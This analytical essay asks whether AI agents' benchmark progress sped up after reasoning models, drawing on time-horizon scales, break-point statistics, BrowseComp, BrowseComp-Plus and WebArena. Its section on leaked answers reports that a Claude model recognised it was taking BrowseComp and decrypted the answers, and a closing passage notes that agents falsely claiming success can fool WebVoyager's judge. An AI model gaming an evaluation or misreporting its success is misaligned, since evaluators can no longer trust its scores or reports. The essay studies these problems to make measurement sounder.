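The time horizon swaps abstract units for human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. The formula is again logistic:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta \log_2(h/t))}$$

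Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's horizon, and $\beta$ measures how much harder tasks get each time their length doubles. On METR's software and research tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. At that value, an agent with a 15-minute horizon has a 35% chance of completing a 30-minute task. If its horizon doubles, the chance rises to 50%.

Each doubling of the horizon adds $\beta$ to the log-odds on every task. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the imaginary agent's steady 1 unit a year would mean the horizon doubles about every seven months, at least on tasks of a single length. So exponential growth in the horizon is the same as steady progress in log-odds, and acceleration on this scale means a shorter doubling time. Plotted in minutes, even steady doubling curves upwards. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If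 progress were measured in minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

This scale requires a human time for each task and a result for each agent on each task, but few agent benchmarks provide both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons when some of these data are missing. For OSWorld, METR took task lengths from recorded human demonstrations and increased them because people completed only 72% of the tasks. It had only overall scores for the agents, so it assumed that $\beta$ was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would reproduce each score. On METR's own tasks, this approach gave estimates within a factor of two of those from the full method. METR warns of large errors when an agent's horizon is far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks.

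The scale also fails when longer tasks are not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR left such benchmarks out of its main analysis. Conversational tool use may have the same problem, since handling a two-minute exchange correctly can depend on an obscure clause in an airline's policy.

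A scale that joins several tests end to end can also create a false acceleration. METR's task suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks. Lewis argues that the longer tasks probably have higher discrimination, in which case steady progress would seem to speed up as agents moved from one set to the other. Composite indexes could have the same flaw, because Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. A single unchanged benchmark has no such join, so there is good reason to examine benchmarks one at a time before combining them.

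### Testing for a break

The usual test fits one straight line to all the scores, then fits separate lines before and after a break date, and compares the fits. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because both can match the single line. A commenter raised this objection to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post that independently tested METR's data. The author replied that the test had penalized the extra parameters.

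The charge it used was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Up to a constant,

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln(\text{RSS}/n) + k \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, $k$ is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line. The lower value wins. Epoch AI's test with joined lines shows how this works in practice. It had 17 record scores on its composite index, so each extra parameter cost ln 17, or about 2.8. The single line had two parameters and the joined lines had four, including the break date. Despite the extra cost of 5.7, BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this to odds of almost 6 to 1 in favour of two lines, which is moderate evidence.

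Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest residual sum of squares, which was in April 2024. A date chosen this way can be very imprecise. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data, the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. In the independent test of METR's data, randomly removing a fifth of the points moved the break to dates ranging from the start of 2023 to May 2024.

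The other drawback is that a search over many dates will often find a break by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their detector still found one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% across different noise levels and record lengths.

A test for acceleration can allow for the search for a break date. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, calculates the Chow F statistic at every release date with at least three models on each side. F is large when two separate lines fit much better than one. The method takes the largest F and uses simulated data to work out how often a search would produce one that large by chance. For one measure, the largest F was 7.2. With ten or more models, that value would easily pass the usual 5% threshold if the date had been fixed beforehand. But a search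 would produce an F that large by chance 12% of the time, and *TasteVal* kept the single line.

Choosing the date of the split beforehand avoids searching the scores for one. Two dates can be taken from the history of products instead: the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the start of 2025. They aren't fully independent of the scores, since people took an interest in reasoning models partly because they scored well, and testing two dates gives two chances of a lucky result. A fixed date can also be wrong. If progress sped up in April 2024, a split in September counts five months of fast progress as "before" and makes the acceleration look smaller than it was.

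A later Epoch AI analysis of its index splits models by type instead of by date. It fits one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, with the two groups overlapping from September 2024 to February 2025. This compares the two types, but does not quite test whether the overall record rose faster. The result also depends on how Epoch AI labels models, and it counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

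Two lines can fit the scores better than one even if no break occurred, because progress may have sped up gradually. A sensible check is to compare how well different curves predict scores they were not fitted to, since a curve that fits noise will tend to predict badly. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves to the first few scores in a series, measured the errors over the next six months, added one more score and repeated the process. Epoch AI then dropped individual scores, or blocks of days, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. However, no curve can reflect a break until it is fitted to some scores from after the break.

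A gradual acceleration can also go unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If the rate of progress rises by 20% every year, progress always looks only slightly faster than the year before, but after four years it is about twice as fast as at the start. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common ways for AI companies to measure accelerating progress, therefore recommends using a trend from a fixed period as the baseline.

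### What a few scores allow

Many agent benchmarks have only a few record scores from before September 2024, sometimes all set within months of each other. A line through two scores always fits them exactly, so it gives a rate of improvement but no estimate of that rate's uncertainty.

Suppose scores scatter around the true trend by 0.3 log-odds units, or about 7 points at a score of 50%. A yearly rate estimated from four evenly spaced scores over one year then has a standard error of about 0.4 units. With one year of such data on each side of the break, a doubling from 1 unit a year to 2 would be less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. With seven scores over two years on each side, the same doubling would be about four standard errors. The precision of the estimate depends at least as much on the time the scores cover as on how many there are.

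A short record of scores can hide a real acceleration or suggest a false one. Epoch AI's index of unusual machine-learning problems showed no break in its trend, and Epoch says one possible reason is that the index had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Different curves can also fit the same few scores. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with a combination of S-shaped curves that eventually flatten, and its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

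### More releases, steeper charts

The best published score on a benchmark changes only when someone publishes a higher one, so progress can accelerate just because developers start releasing models more often.

More frequent releases can make steady progress look like an acceleration. In a hypothetical example, developers' unreleased models improve by a steady 1 unit a year. The developers release one model on 1 January 2023, another on 1 January 2024, and then one every three months from 1 January 2025. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2024, the record score rises by 1 unit, or 0.5 units a year. By the end of 2025, the latest release dates from 1 October and scores 2.75 units above the first. The record has therefore risen by 1.75 units in 2025, which is 3.5 times the earlier annual rate.

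Interpolation corrects for this by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. On 31 December 2024 the line has almost reached the January model's level of 2 units, and the rate is 1 unit a year both before and after that date. Interpolation also gives each day equal weight, so a month with five releases does not count five times as much as a month with one.

Interpolation misdates sudden gains. If a new training method caused a jump in January 2025 and the previous record was set a year earlier, the interpolated line would rise throughout that year and place most of the gain before the method existed. When a long gap between records spans the break date, it makes sense to calculate the rates with and without interpolation. Interpolation also adds no evidence, since a thousand daily values drawn between 17 records contain no more information than the records themselves.

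More frequent testing also raises records through luck, which interpolation can't fix. If ten equally good agents each attempt 165 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, and their results are independent, the highest score will be about 56% on average. The record on a benchmark that suddenly attracts many entrants will therefore rise by a few points from luck alone.

### A common procedure

The comparisons for web research, websites, desktops and conversational tool use follow the same steps.

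1. List the best published scores in order, with the date, scaffold and test version of each.
2. Find the record on 12 September 2024 and on 1 January 2025, where the benchmark is old enough. If that record is many months old, also interpolate to the next one.
3. Calculate the yearly gain before and after each date, in percentage points and in log-odds.
4. Mark any change of scaffold or test version, and do not join scores from different versions into one trend.

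For example, suppose a benchmark's record score was 12% in March 2024, 20% in September 2024 and 50% in September 2025. The rate of improvement nearly doubled in percentage points, from 16 to 30 a year. In log-odds, it rose only from 1.2 to 1.4 a year, a difference far too small to establish with three scores. Steady growth in log-odds would explain most of the apparent acceleration.

A large rise on both scales is harder to explain away. A rise in log-odds alone is harder to interpret, particularly above about 80%, where the ceiling and the spread of task difficulty affect it most. The time horizon is only a supplement, because most of these benchmarks lack the human completion times and task-by-task results it requires.

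Scaffold changes deserve as much attention as dates. Wei and colleagues' prompt change for o4-mini raised its score by 1.1 log-odds units, more than the imaginary agent gains in a year. The most informative comparisons are between older and newer models run in the same scaffold with the same step limits, even when none of the scores was a record.

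## Did web research improve faster?

Agents improved greatly at web research in 2025 and early 2026, but the published scores cannot show that they improved faster than before, because the main test dates only from April 2025. Scores rose sharply with the first reasoning model that OpenAI trained to browse and kept rising quickly for about a year, but the record has hardly moved since April 2026.

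### What BrowseComp measures

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are hard to answer but easy to check because of how human trainers wrote them. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, a trainer started from a fact and described it by several features, each of which fits a very large number of other things.

The trainers then checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five Google searches, and that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of deep research all failed to find it. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes, and many take far longer. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that people who attempted 1,255 of the questions answered 29.2% of them within two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the official ones, so people got about a quarter of the questions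 right.

OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, describing it as an incomplete but useful test of browsing, as they are of programming. BrowseComp rewards persistence and inventive searching, but it does not test whether an agent can weigh conflicting sources or write a sound report.

### What the launch scores separate

OpenAI tested several of its own models when it published the benchmark. Their scores fit into a small grid.

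| | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Not a reasoning model | Near zero (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5) | Near zero (GPT-4o) |
| Reasoning model | Nearly 10% (o1) | 51.5% (deep research) |

Browsing alone barely improved GPT-4o's score. Reasoning alone helped o1 somewhat. It had to answer from memory, but it could think of candidates and compare them with the clues. If the two gains added up, a reasoning model with a browser would score a little over 10%. Deep research scored about five times that, so either reasoning and browsing make each other more useful, or something else about deep research raised its score.

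Deep research also used a newer model than o1. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes it as an early version of o3. Weights & Biases note that the agent training used tasks resembling those in BrowseComp. The grid has no score for o1 with a browser, or for o3 with a browser but no agent training. Those two scores would show how much of the gain from 10% to 51.5% came from browsing, the better model and the training.

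O3 itself is a partial substitute. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a compilation of published results, lists its score as 49.7%. Deep research answered about 23 more questions correctly, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools in general, so this is some evidence that training specifically on browsing added little to general training in tool use. The comparison doesn't show how a model with neither kind of training would do.

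OpenAI's trainers threw out questions that GPT-4o, o1 or the early deep research model could answer, which also lowered these scores. GPT-4o scored near zero partly because of this screening.

### The record since 2025

The table lists single agents by the date of their release. It leaves out teams of agents working in parallel, which have reached 93.3%.

| Date | System | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
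| 2 February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 49.7% | −0.01 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 68.9% | 0.80 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 77.9% | 1.26 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.9% | 1.81 |
| March or April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 89.3% | 2.12 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 90.1% | 2.21 |
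| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 90.4% | 2.24 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 91.2% | 2.34 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.8% | 2.29 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 2.38 |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*. Most of the others come from Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard of published results, and the o3 and ChatGPT agent scores come from Wizwand. Compilers like these can copy a score wrongly or misdate it. The date for GPT-5.4 Pro is uncertain, for instance, because Steel.dev took the score from OpenAI's announcement of the next model.

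Four stretches of the record give these yearly rates:

| Period | Days | Points gained | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research to ChatGPT agent | 165 | 17.4 | 39 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 9.0 | 22 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 133 | 12.2 | 34 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra | 133 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The first rate depends on whether deep research is dated to February 2025, when it was on sale, or to April, when OpenAI published its BrowseComp score. Counting from April would raise the rate by more than half. Allowing for that uncertainty, progress in log-odds was fairly steady through 2025 and probably faster in the first months of 2026.

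After that, the record barely rose. It gained 12.2 points in the second-to-last period in the table and 1.4 in the last, which was equally long. A gain of 1.4 points is about 18 questions, and two equally good agents could differ by roughly that much by chance.

Faulty questions could make the slowdown look worse than it is. If 5% of the questions have no reachable, correct official answer, the ceiling is 95%. Measured against that ceiling, the last two rates become 3.8 and 1.0 log-odds units a year, so progress still slows to about a quarter of its earlier rate. The ceiling cannot be much lower than 95%, because one team of agents scored 93.3%.

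A better explanation is that the record mixes two product lines. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro are expensive versions of OpenAI's models, and the ordinary versions scored well below them. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.4 at 82.7% and GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 90.4%, a gain of 6 points over GPT-5.5 in 77 days, or about 2.6 log-odds units a year. So the ordinary models kept improving quickly until July while the record barely rose, and Sol matched GPT-5.5 Pro at about an eighth of the price per token. Small models improved too. AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, scored 84.0% in September 2026, slightly above the revised score Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.6, its flagship in February. The benchmark can no longer separate the best agents once they score above 90%, but it still measures progress among weaker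 ones.

Differences between scaffolds, the software around each model, make all these rates less certain. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, warns that these differences mean BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% with one method of shortening its history and 78.6% with another, a larger difference than the whole gain in the record between July and December 2025.

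*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents find answers or already know them, tested eleven recent models in the same scaffold, without such shortening. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1%, against 82.7% in OpenAI's own test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0%, against 85.9% in Google's. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore probably comes from laboratories building better scaffolds for this kind of task.

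### Better models or better search tools?

An agent on the live web also depends on its search engine, which changes over time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this source of variation by giving every agent the same fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

To build the collection, they first gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer each question, and added pages where they were not. To make the search hard, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and added the results as distractions. This left 830 usable questions, each with about six supporting documents.

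Chen and colleagues then paired each model with different retrievers, programs that choose which documents to return for a query. BM25, a classic method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network, represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's, so it can match a clue to a page that uses different words. With either retriever, the agent saw the opening of each of the top five documents.

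| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question, with the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.86% | 10.36% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 10.2 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 21.7 |

Both the model and the retriever matter, but the model matters more. Replacing BM25 with a better retriever added 14 points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with the better retriever. In log-odds, changing the retriever added between 0.6 and 1.2 units, and changing the model added between 1.5 and 2.0.

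The stronger models are better at finding the documents. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.49% of the questions. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so reading the evidence and drawing the conclusion mostly didn't require long reasoning. When it had to search with the better retriever, GPT-4.1 found 37% of the supporting documents, while GPT-5 found 79%.

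Longer reasoning seems to help partly because it leads to more searching. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B has adjustable reasoning effort, so it can be compared at different effort levels with the same weights and retriever. At low effort, it made about 2 searches per question and scored 24.9%. At high effort, it made about 18 and scored 42.9%. This fills a little of the gap in the launch results, because only the amount of reasoning and the resulting behavior changed. But since the model also searched more, a gain from reasoning is hard to separate from a gain from using more resources.

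Search-R1 suggests that reinforcement learning on search tasks is not enough by itself. Its developers trained it to search, yet it made fewer than two searches per question and did no better than Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, when both used the better retriever. The two models started from different weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. But an agent that stops after two searches will fail most BrowseComp questions regardless of its training.

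These results limit how much of the rise in BrowseComp scores better search tools can explain. On their project page, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, about 10 points less than with the best retriever on the fixed collection. A better search engine alone could therefore account for a good part of the 22.6-point rise from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra. But deep research scored about 50 points higher than GPT-4o with browsing, a difference more than twice as large as any gain from changing the retriever in these tests.

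But the fixed collection is easier to search than the web. It is small, and the researchers dropped questions when o3 returned no usable evidence or people could not confirm it, so the remaining questions probably tend to have answers that are easier to find. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score with the better retriever fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. They did not repeat this test with the stronger models. In *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) have since moved the same questions to a collection of 553 million documents, because the evidence and distracting documents in the original were chosen to suit the questions.

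### Remembered answers

A model that already knows an answer needs to search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested how often this happens by turning off all tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. That is high for a test of searching, though it isn't comparable with o1's 10%, which allowed only a single attempt.

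The researchers then gave six models a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus and removed every document that supported the right answer. On average, the models had answered 26.1% of the questions from memory, but they answered only 6.2% with this search tool. More than half of the agents' queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. The researchers concluded that agents mainly guess from memory and use search to confirm the guess.

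This reading is plausible but a little harsh. Guessing an answer and then checking it is a sensible way to solve a BrowseComp question, and people do it too. When the researchers had hidden the evidence for a correct guess, an agent that dropped the guess after many searches found no support may have been showing good judgement.

Questions about recent facts give better evidence. The paper's own benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools and the same scaffold, nine of the eleven models scored between 27 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 fell least, from 51.4% to 37.6%. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new ones do not seem inherently harder.

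Newer models tend to know more, so answers from memory could also distort the trend. The study included two successive models from each of three developers.

| Older and newer model | Gain on BrowseComp | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro | 10.0 points | 0.7 points |
| GLM-5.0 and GLM-5.1 | 9.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

DeepSeek's improvement nearly disappears on the new questions, while the other two developers keep more than half of theirs. With 335 questions, each gain in the right-hand column is uncertain by several points. Three pairs are too few to say how much of the record comes from memory, but they are a good reason not to attribute the whole rise on BrowseComp to better searching.

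### Leaked answers

Contamination is a narrower problem, in which the agent comes across the test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp answers leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can find them while searching. Anthropic also found cases where the model recognised that it was taking the test and decrypted the answers.

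Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of exposure. The mildest is a search result that points to the benchmark, such as a link to its data. A more serious one is a page containing the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. The worst is a page with both the question and the answer. They searched for all three in records of agents' work on six medical tests.

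Leaks were common in the older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Agents that retrieved a leaked answer were right more than 95% of the time. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated overall scores by no more than 4%, partly because agents would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. They did not measure leaks in BrowseComp, whose questions probably leak less than exam questions that students copy from site to site.

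The best available figures for BrowseComp are Anthropic's corrections to its own scores. An improved detection system found solutions that the first one had missed.

| Model and set-up | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, team of agents | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, team of agents | 82.62% | 82.07% |

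For the single agents, Anthropic marked the flagged solutions as wrong, 3 for Opus and 9 for Sonnet. That may overcorrect, because an agent that saw a leaked answer might have found it without the leak. For the teams, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the flagged questions. The Opus team still answered 8 of its 11 correctly, and Anthropic reports that the Sonnet team answered 5 of its 11.

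These corrections cover only what the first system missed, so the total effect would be larger in a test without any filtering. Still, a correction of less than one point cannot explain a 40-point rise. The correction is close to the 1.4-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which is another reason to ignore the order of the models above 90%. Leaks also accumulate as more people write about a benchmark, so they probably raise later scores more than earlier ones.

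### Why there is no "before"

BrowseComp came out after both of the dates that could separate "before" from "after". The only score from a model older than September 2024 is GPT-4o's, and one score isn't enough to estimate a rate of improvement. Testing even older models wouldn't help, since a model weaker than GPT-4o would also score near zero. Converting the scores to log-odds wouldn't help either, because that close to zero, a difference of 19 questions, between 0.5% and 2%, is about as large on that scale as the record's yearly gain from 2025 to 2026.

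SimpleQA, an easier test of basic facts, can't measure the progress that followed the first reasoning models. According to InfoQ, OpenAI considered it already saturated by models with fast browsing tools, such as GPT-4o. Agents had therefore made real progress at looking things up before reasoning models, but BrowseComp is too hard to measure that earlier progress.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, still leaves enough room for scores to rise. OpenAI reported 3.3% for GPT-4o, 9.1% for o1 and 26.6% for deep research with browsing and a tool for running code. By September 2026, OpenAI listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools. The top score has therefore risen by about 1 log-odds unit a year since deep research, somewhat slower than the 1.5 on BrowseComp. But the exam tests academic knowledge at least as much as searching,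 and GPT-4o's low score makes the earlier rate just as uncertain here.

The most promising older test is GAIA, a set of practical questions for general assistants that researchers presented at a conference in May 2024. It has scores from before o1-preview, and deep research set a new record on it in February 2025. But it mixes web research with other tool use, so a faster rise in scores would not show which skill had improved. Contamination is also likely to be worse there, because its questions have been public for longer. *LiveBrowseComp* found that every model it tested could answer at least a fifth of GAIA's questions without any tools, given four attempts.

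Chen and colleagues tested only models from 2025, but researchers could still build a "before" series by running models from 2023 and 2024 on BrowseComp-Plus. Its documents do not change, so old and new models would search the same collection, with the same retriever and limits. GPT-4.1 scored 35.42% with the better retriever, which suggests that some earlier models without long reasoning would score far enough above zero to give a usable rate of improvement.

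## Did agents that operate websites improve faster?

Unlike BrowseComp, WebArena has scores from before reasoning models, starting in July 2023, fourteen months before o1-preview. These scores are mostly evidence against an acceleration, since about two-thirds of the rise in the record score came before 2025. However, results on a newer test that uses live websites improved suddenly at the start of 2025, which does suggest an acceleration.

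### What WebArena measures

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave agents copied websites, a map, a calculator and an offline Wikipedia. The researchers wrote 241 task templates and filled in the blanks in different ways to make 812 tasks.

When a task asks for information, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, certain words, or a judgment by GPT-4 that the two answers mean the same. When a task is to write a post, such as a question about whether people need a car in New York, a program checks that the newest post is in the right forum and contains the right words. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, and the agent passes by saying so. The published scores imply about 36 such tasks, so an agent that called every task impossible would score about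 4%.

Five computer science students attempted one task from each of WebArena's 170 templates and completed 78.24% of them, taking 110 seconds on average. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites this figure as evidence that many WebArena tasks cannot be done. That reading is doubtful because Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the failures to misread instructions and incomplete work, such as giving a distance instead of a travel time. The human score is a rough reference point that agents could exceed.

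The first agents did far worse. GPT-4 scored 14.41%, or 11.70% when its prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. The instruction lowered the score because GPT-4 stopped early on more than half of the feasible tasks.

### The record before and after the break

Most of the later scores below come from Steel.dev, and the last comes from Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*. The maker of Jace.AI, a commercial agent, reported its score without disclosing the model. Jace.AI scored so far above all other agents in 2024 that the table also lists the best scores without it.

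| Date | Agent | Model behind it | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | WebArena's own agent | GPT-4 | 14.4% | −1.78 |
| April 2024 | SteP | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% | −0.69 |
| August 2024 | WebPilot | GPT-4o | 37.2% | −0.52 |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | Undisclosed | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.7% | −0.17 |
| December 2024 | ScribeAgent | GPT-4o and a specially trained 32B model | 53.0% | 0.12 |
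| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Computer-Using Agent | 58.1% | 0.33 |
| February 2025 | CUGA (IBM) | Undisclosed | 61.7% | 0.48 |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 0.75 |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | 0.91 |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro and a specially trained 72B model | 71.6% | 0.92 |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.2% | 1.00 |
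| May 2026 | cotomi Act | Not stated | 75.7% | 1.14 |

WebTactix's makers claim 74.3%, but they leave out 13 tasks. The table counts its 594 successes against all 812.

The yearly rates depend on whether Jace.AI counts. The "before" period runs from mid-July 2023 to the break date, and the "after" period runs from then to the May 2026 record.

| Break date | Record at the break | Points per year, before and after | Log-odds per year, before and after |
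|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024, with Jace.AI | 57.1% | 37 and 11 | 1.8 and 0.5 |
| 12 September 2024, without it | 37.2% | 20 and 23 | 1.1 and 1.0 |
| 1 January 2025, with Jace.AI | 57.1% | 29 and 14 | 1.4 and 0.6 |
| 1 January 2025, without it | 53.0% | 26 and 17 | 1.3 and 0.8 |

Only one of the eight comparisons shows faster progress after the break. The difference is small and depends on a gap between records. Interpolating between WebPilot in August 2024 and AgentOccam-Judge in October gives a record of about 41% on 12 September, which makes the rate in points slightly lower after the break than before it.

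Broken checks could hide some late progress by keeping scores below 100%. If they capped scores at 80%, progress without Jace.AI would be 1.5 log-odds units a year before the January break and 1.6 after it, and 1.2 before the September break and 1.8 after it. With Jace.AI included, progress would still slow at both dates. But a cap that low would mean one task in five was impossible to pass.

WebArena is a counterexample to the claim that progress on agent benchmarks generally sped up after reasoning models and reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Operator was the first agent on the list whose maker says it used such reinforcement learning. It scored only one point higher than Jace.AI had five months earlier, and five points higher than ScribeAgent.

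The later scores in the series may understate what the best models can do. OpenAI's latest entry on Steel.dev's list is Operator, and smaller teams set most of the records after it. A lab that put its newest model in a scaffold designed for WebArena might well beat 75.7%.

### Scaffolds built for the test

Much of the early progress came from changes to the software around the model. For example, Agent Workflow Memory, from September 2024, uses a model during the test to judge which of its attempts succeeded, then saves those as procedures for later tasks. Each WebArena template produces more than three tasks on average, so a procedure that worked for one can often help with the next. Agent Workflow Memory scored 35.5% with the same version of GPT-4 that had earlier scored about 14%.

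GPT-4o scored 13.1% on WebArena in 2024 with the WebArena team's own prompt. *WebOperator* (2025) used it in a tree search, in which the agent considers several possible actions and can return to an earlier point if one fails. Steel.dev lists that result as 54.6%, though it could not confirm which version of GPT-4o the team used. The two scores differ by 2.1 log-odds units, about 70% of the record's total rise since 2023, even though GPT-4o doesn't reason at length.

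Newer models depend on the scaffold just as much. On a revised version of WebArena, GPT-5 scored 26.4% in a basic scaffold and 86.3% in the best one, according to Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)*.

Some of these scaffolds were also tailored to WebArena's sites. Wizwand marks SteP, CUGA, Operator and OpAgent as having received site-specific hints. In *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, Marreed, Oved and colleagues at IBM (2025) credit their record to repeated rounds of evaluation, analysis and refinement. That is sensible engineering, but if developers repair failures one by one on a fixed set of sites, the score will rise faster than the agent's ability on other sites. The current record-holder, cotomi Act, received hints only about the format of its answers, so its score is probably better evidence of general skill.

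Comparisons in general-purpose scaffolds suggest that the models themselves improved more slowly. Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)* lists GPT-4o at 31.5% in a scaffold called BrowserGym, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.8% in a different one. Gemini came out 21 months later, so the gain is about 0.5 log-odds units a year, well below the rate at which the record rose before 2025.

In the same list, o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, scored 29.9% in BrowserGym, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, scored 13.6%. Reasoning seems to have helped a small model a lot, although OpenAI has not said how similar the two are in size. Even so, o1-mini did not outscore the ordinary GPT-4o.

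### What happened on live websites

A scaffold designer can study WebArena's few sites in detail, but not the whole web. Scores on WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites, seemed to show that agents had nearly mastered ordinary browsing by early 2025. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's agent scored 87% and Browser Use, an open-source agent, scored 89%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress* that WebVoyager greatly exaggerated these agents' abilities. They built a crude agent that could only search Google and open a result, and it completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. WebVoyager's automatic judge also reads the agent's final message, so an agent that wrongly claims success can pass.

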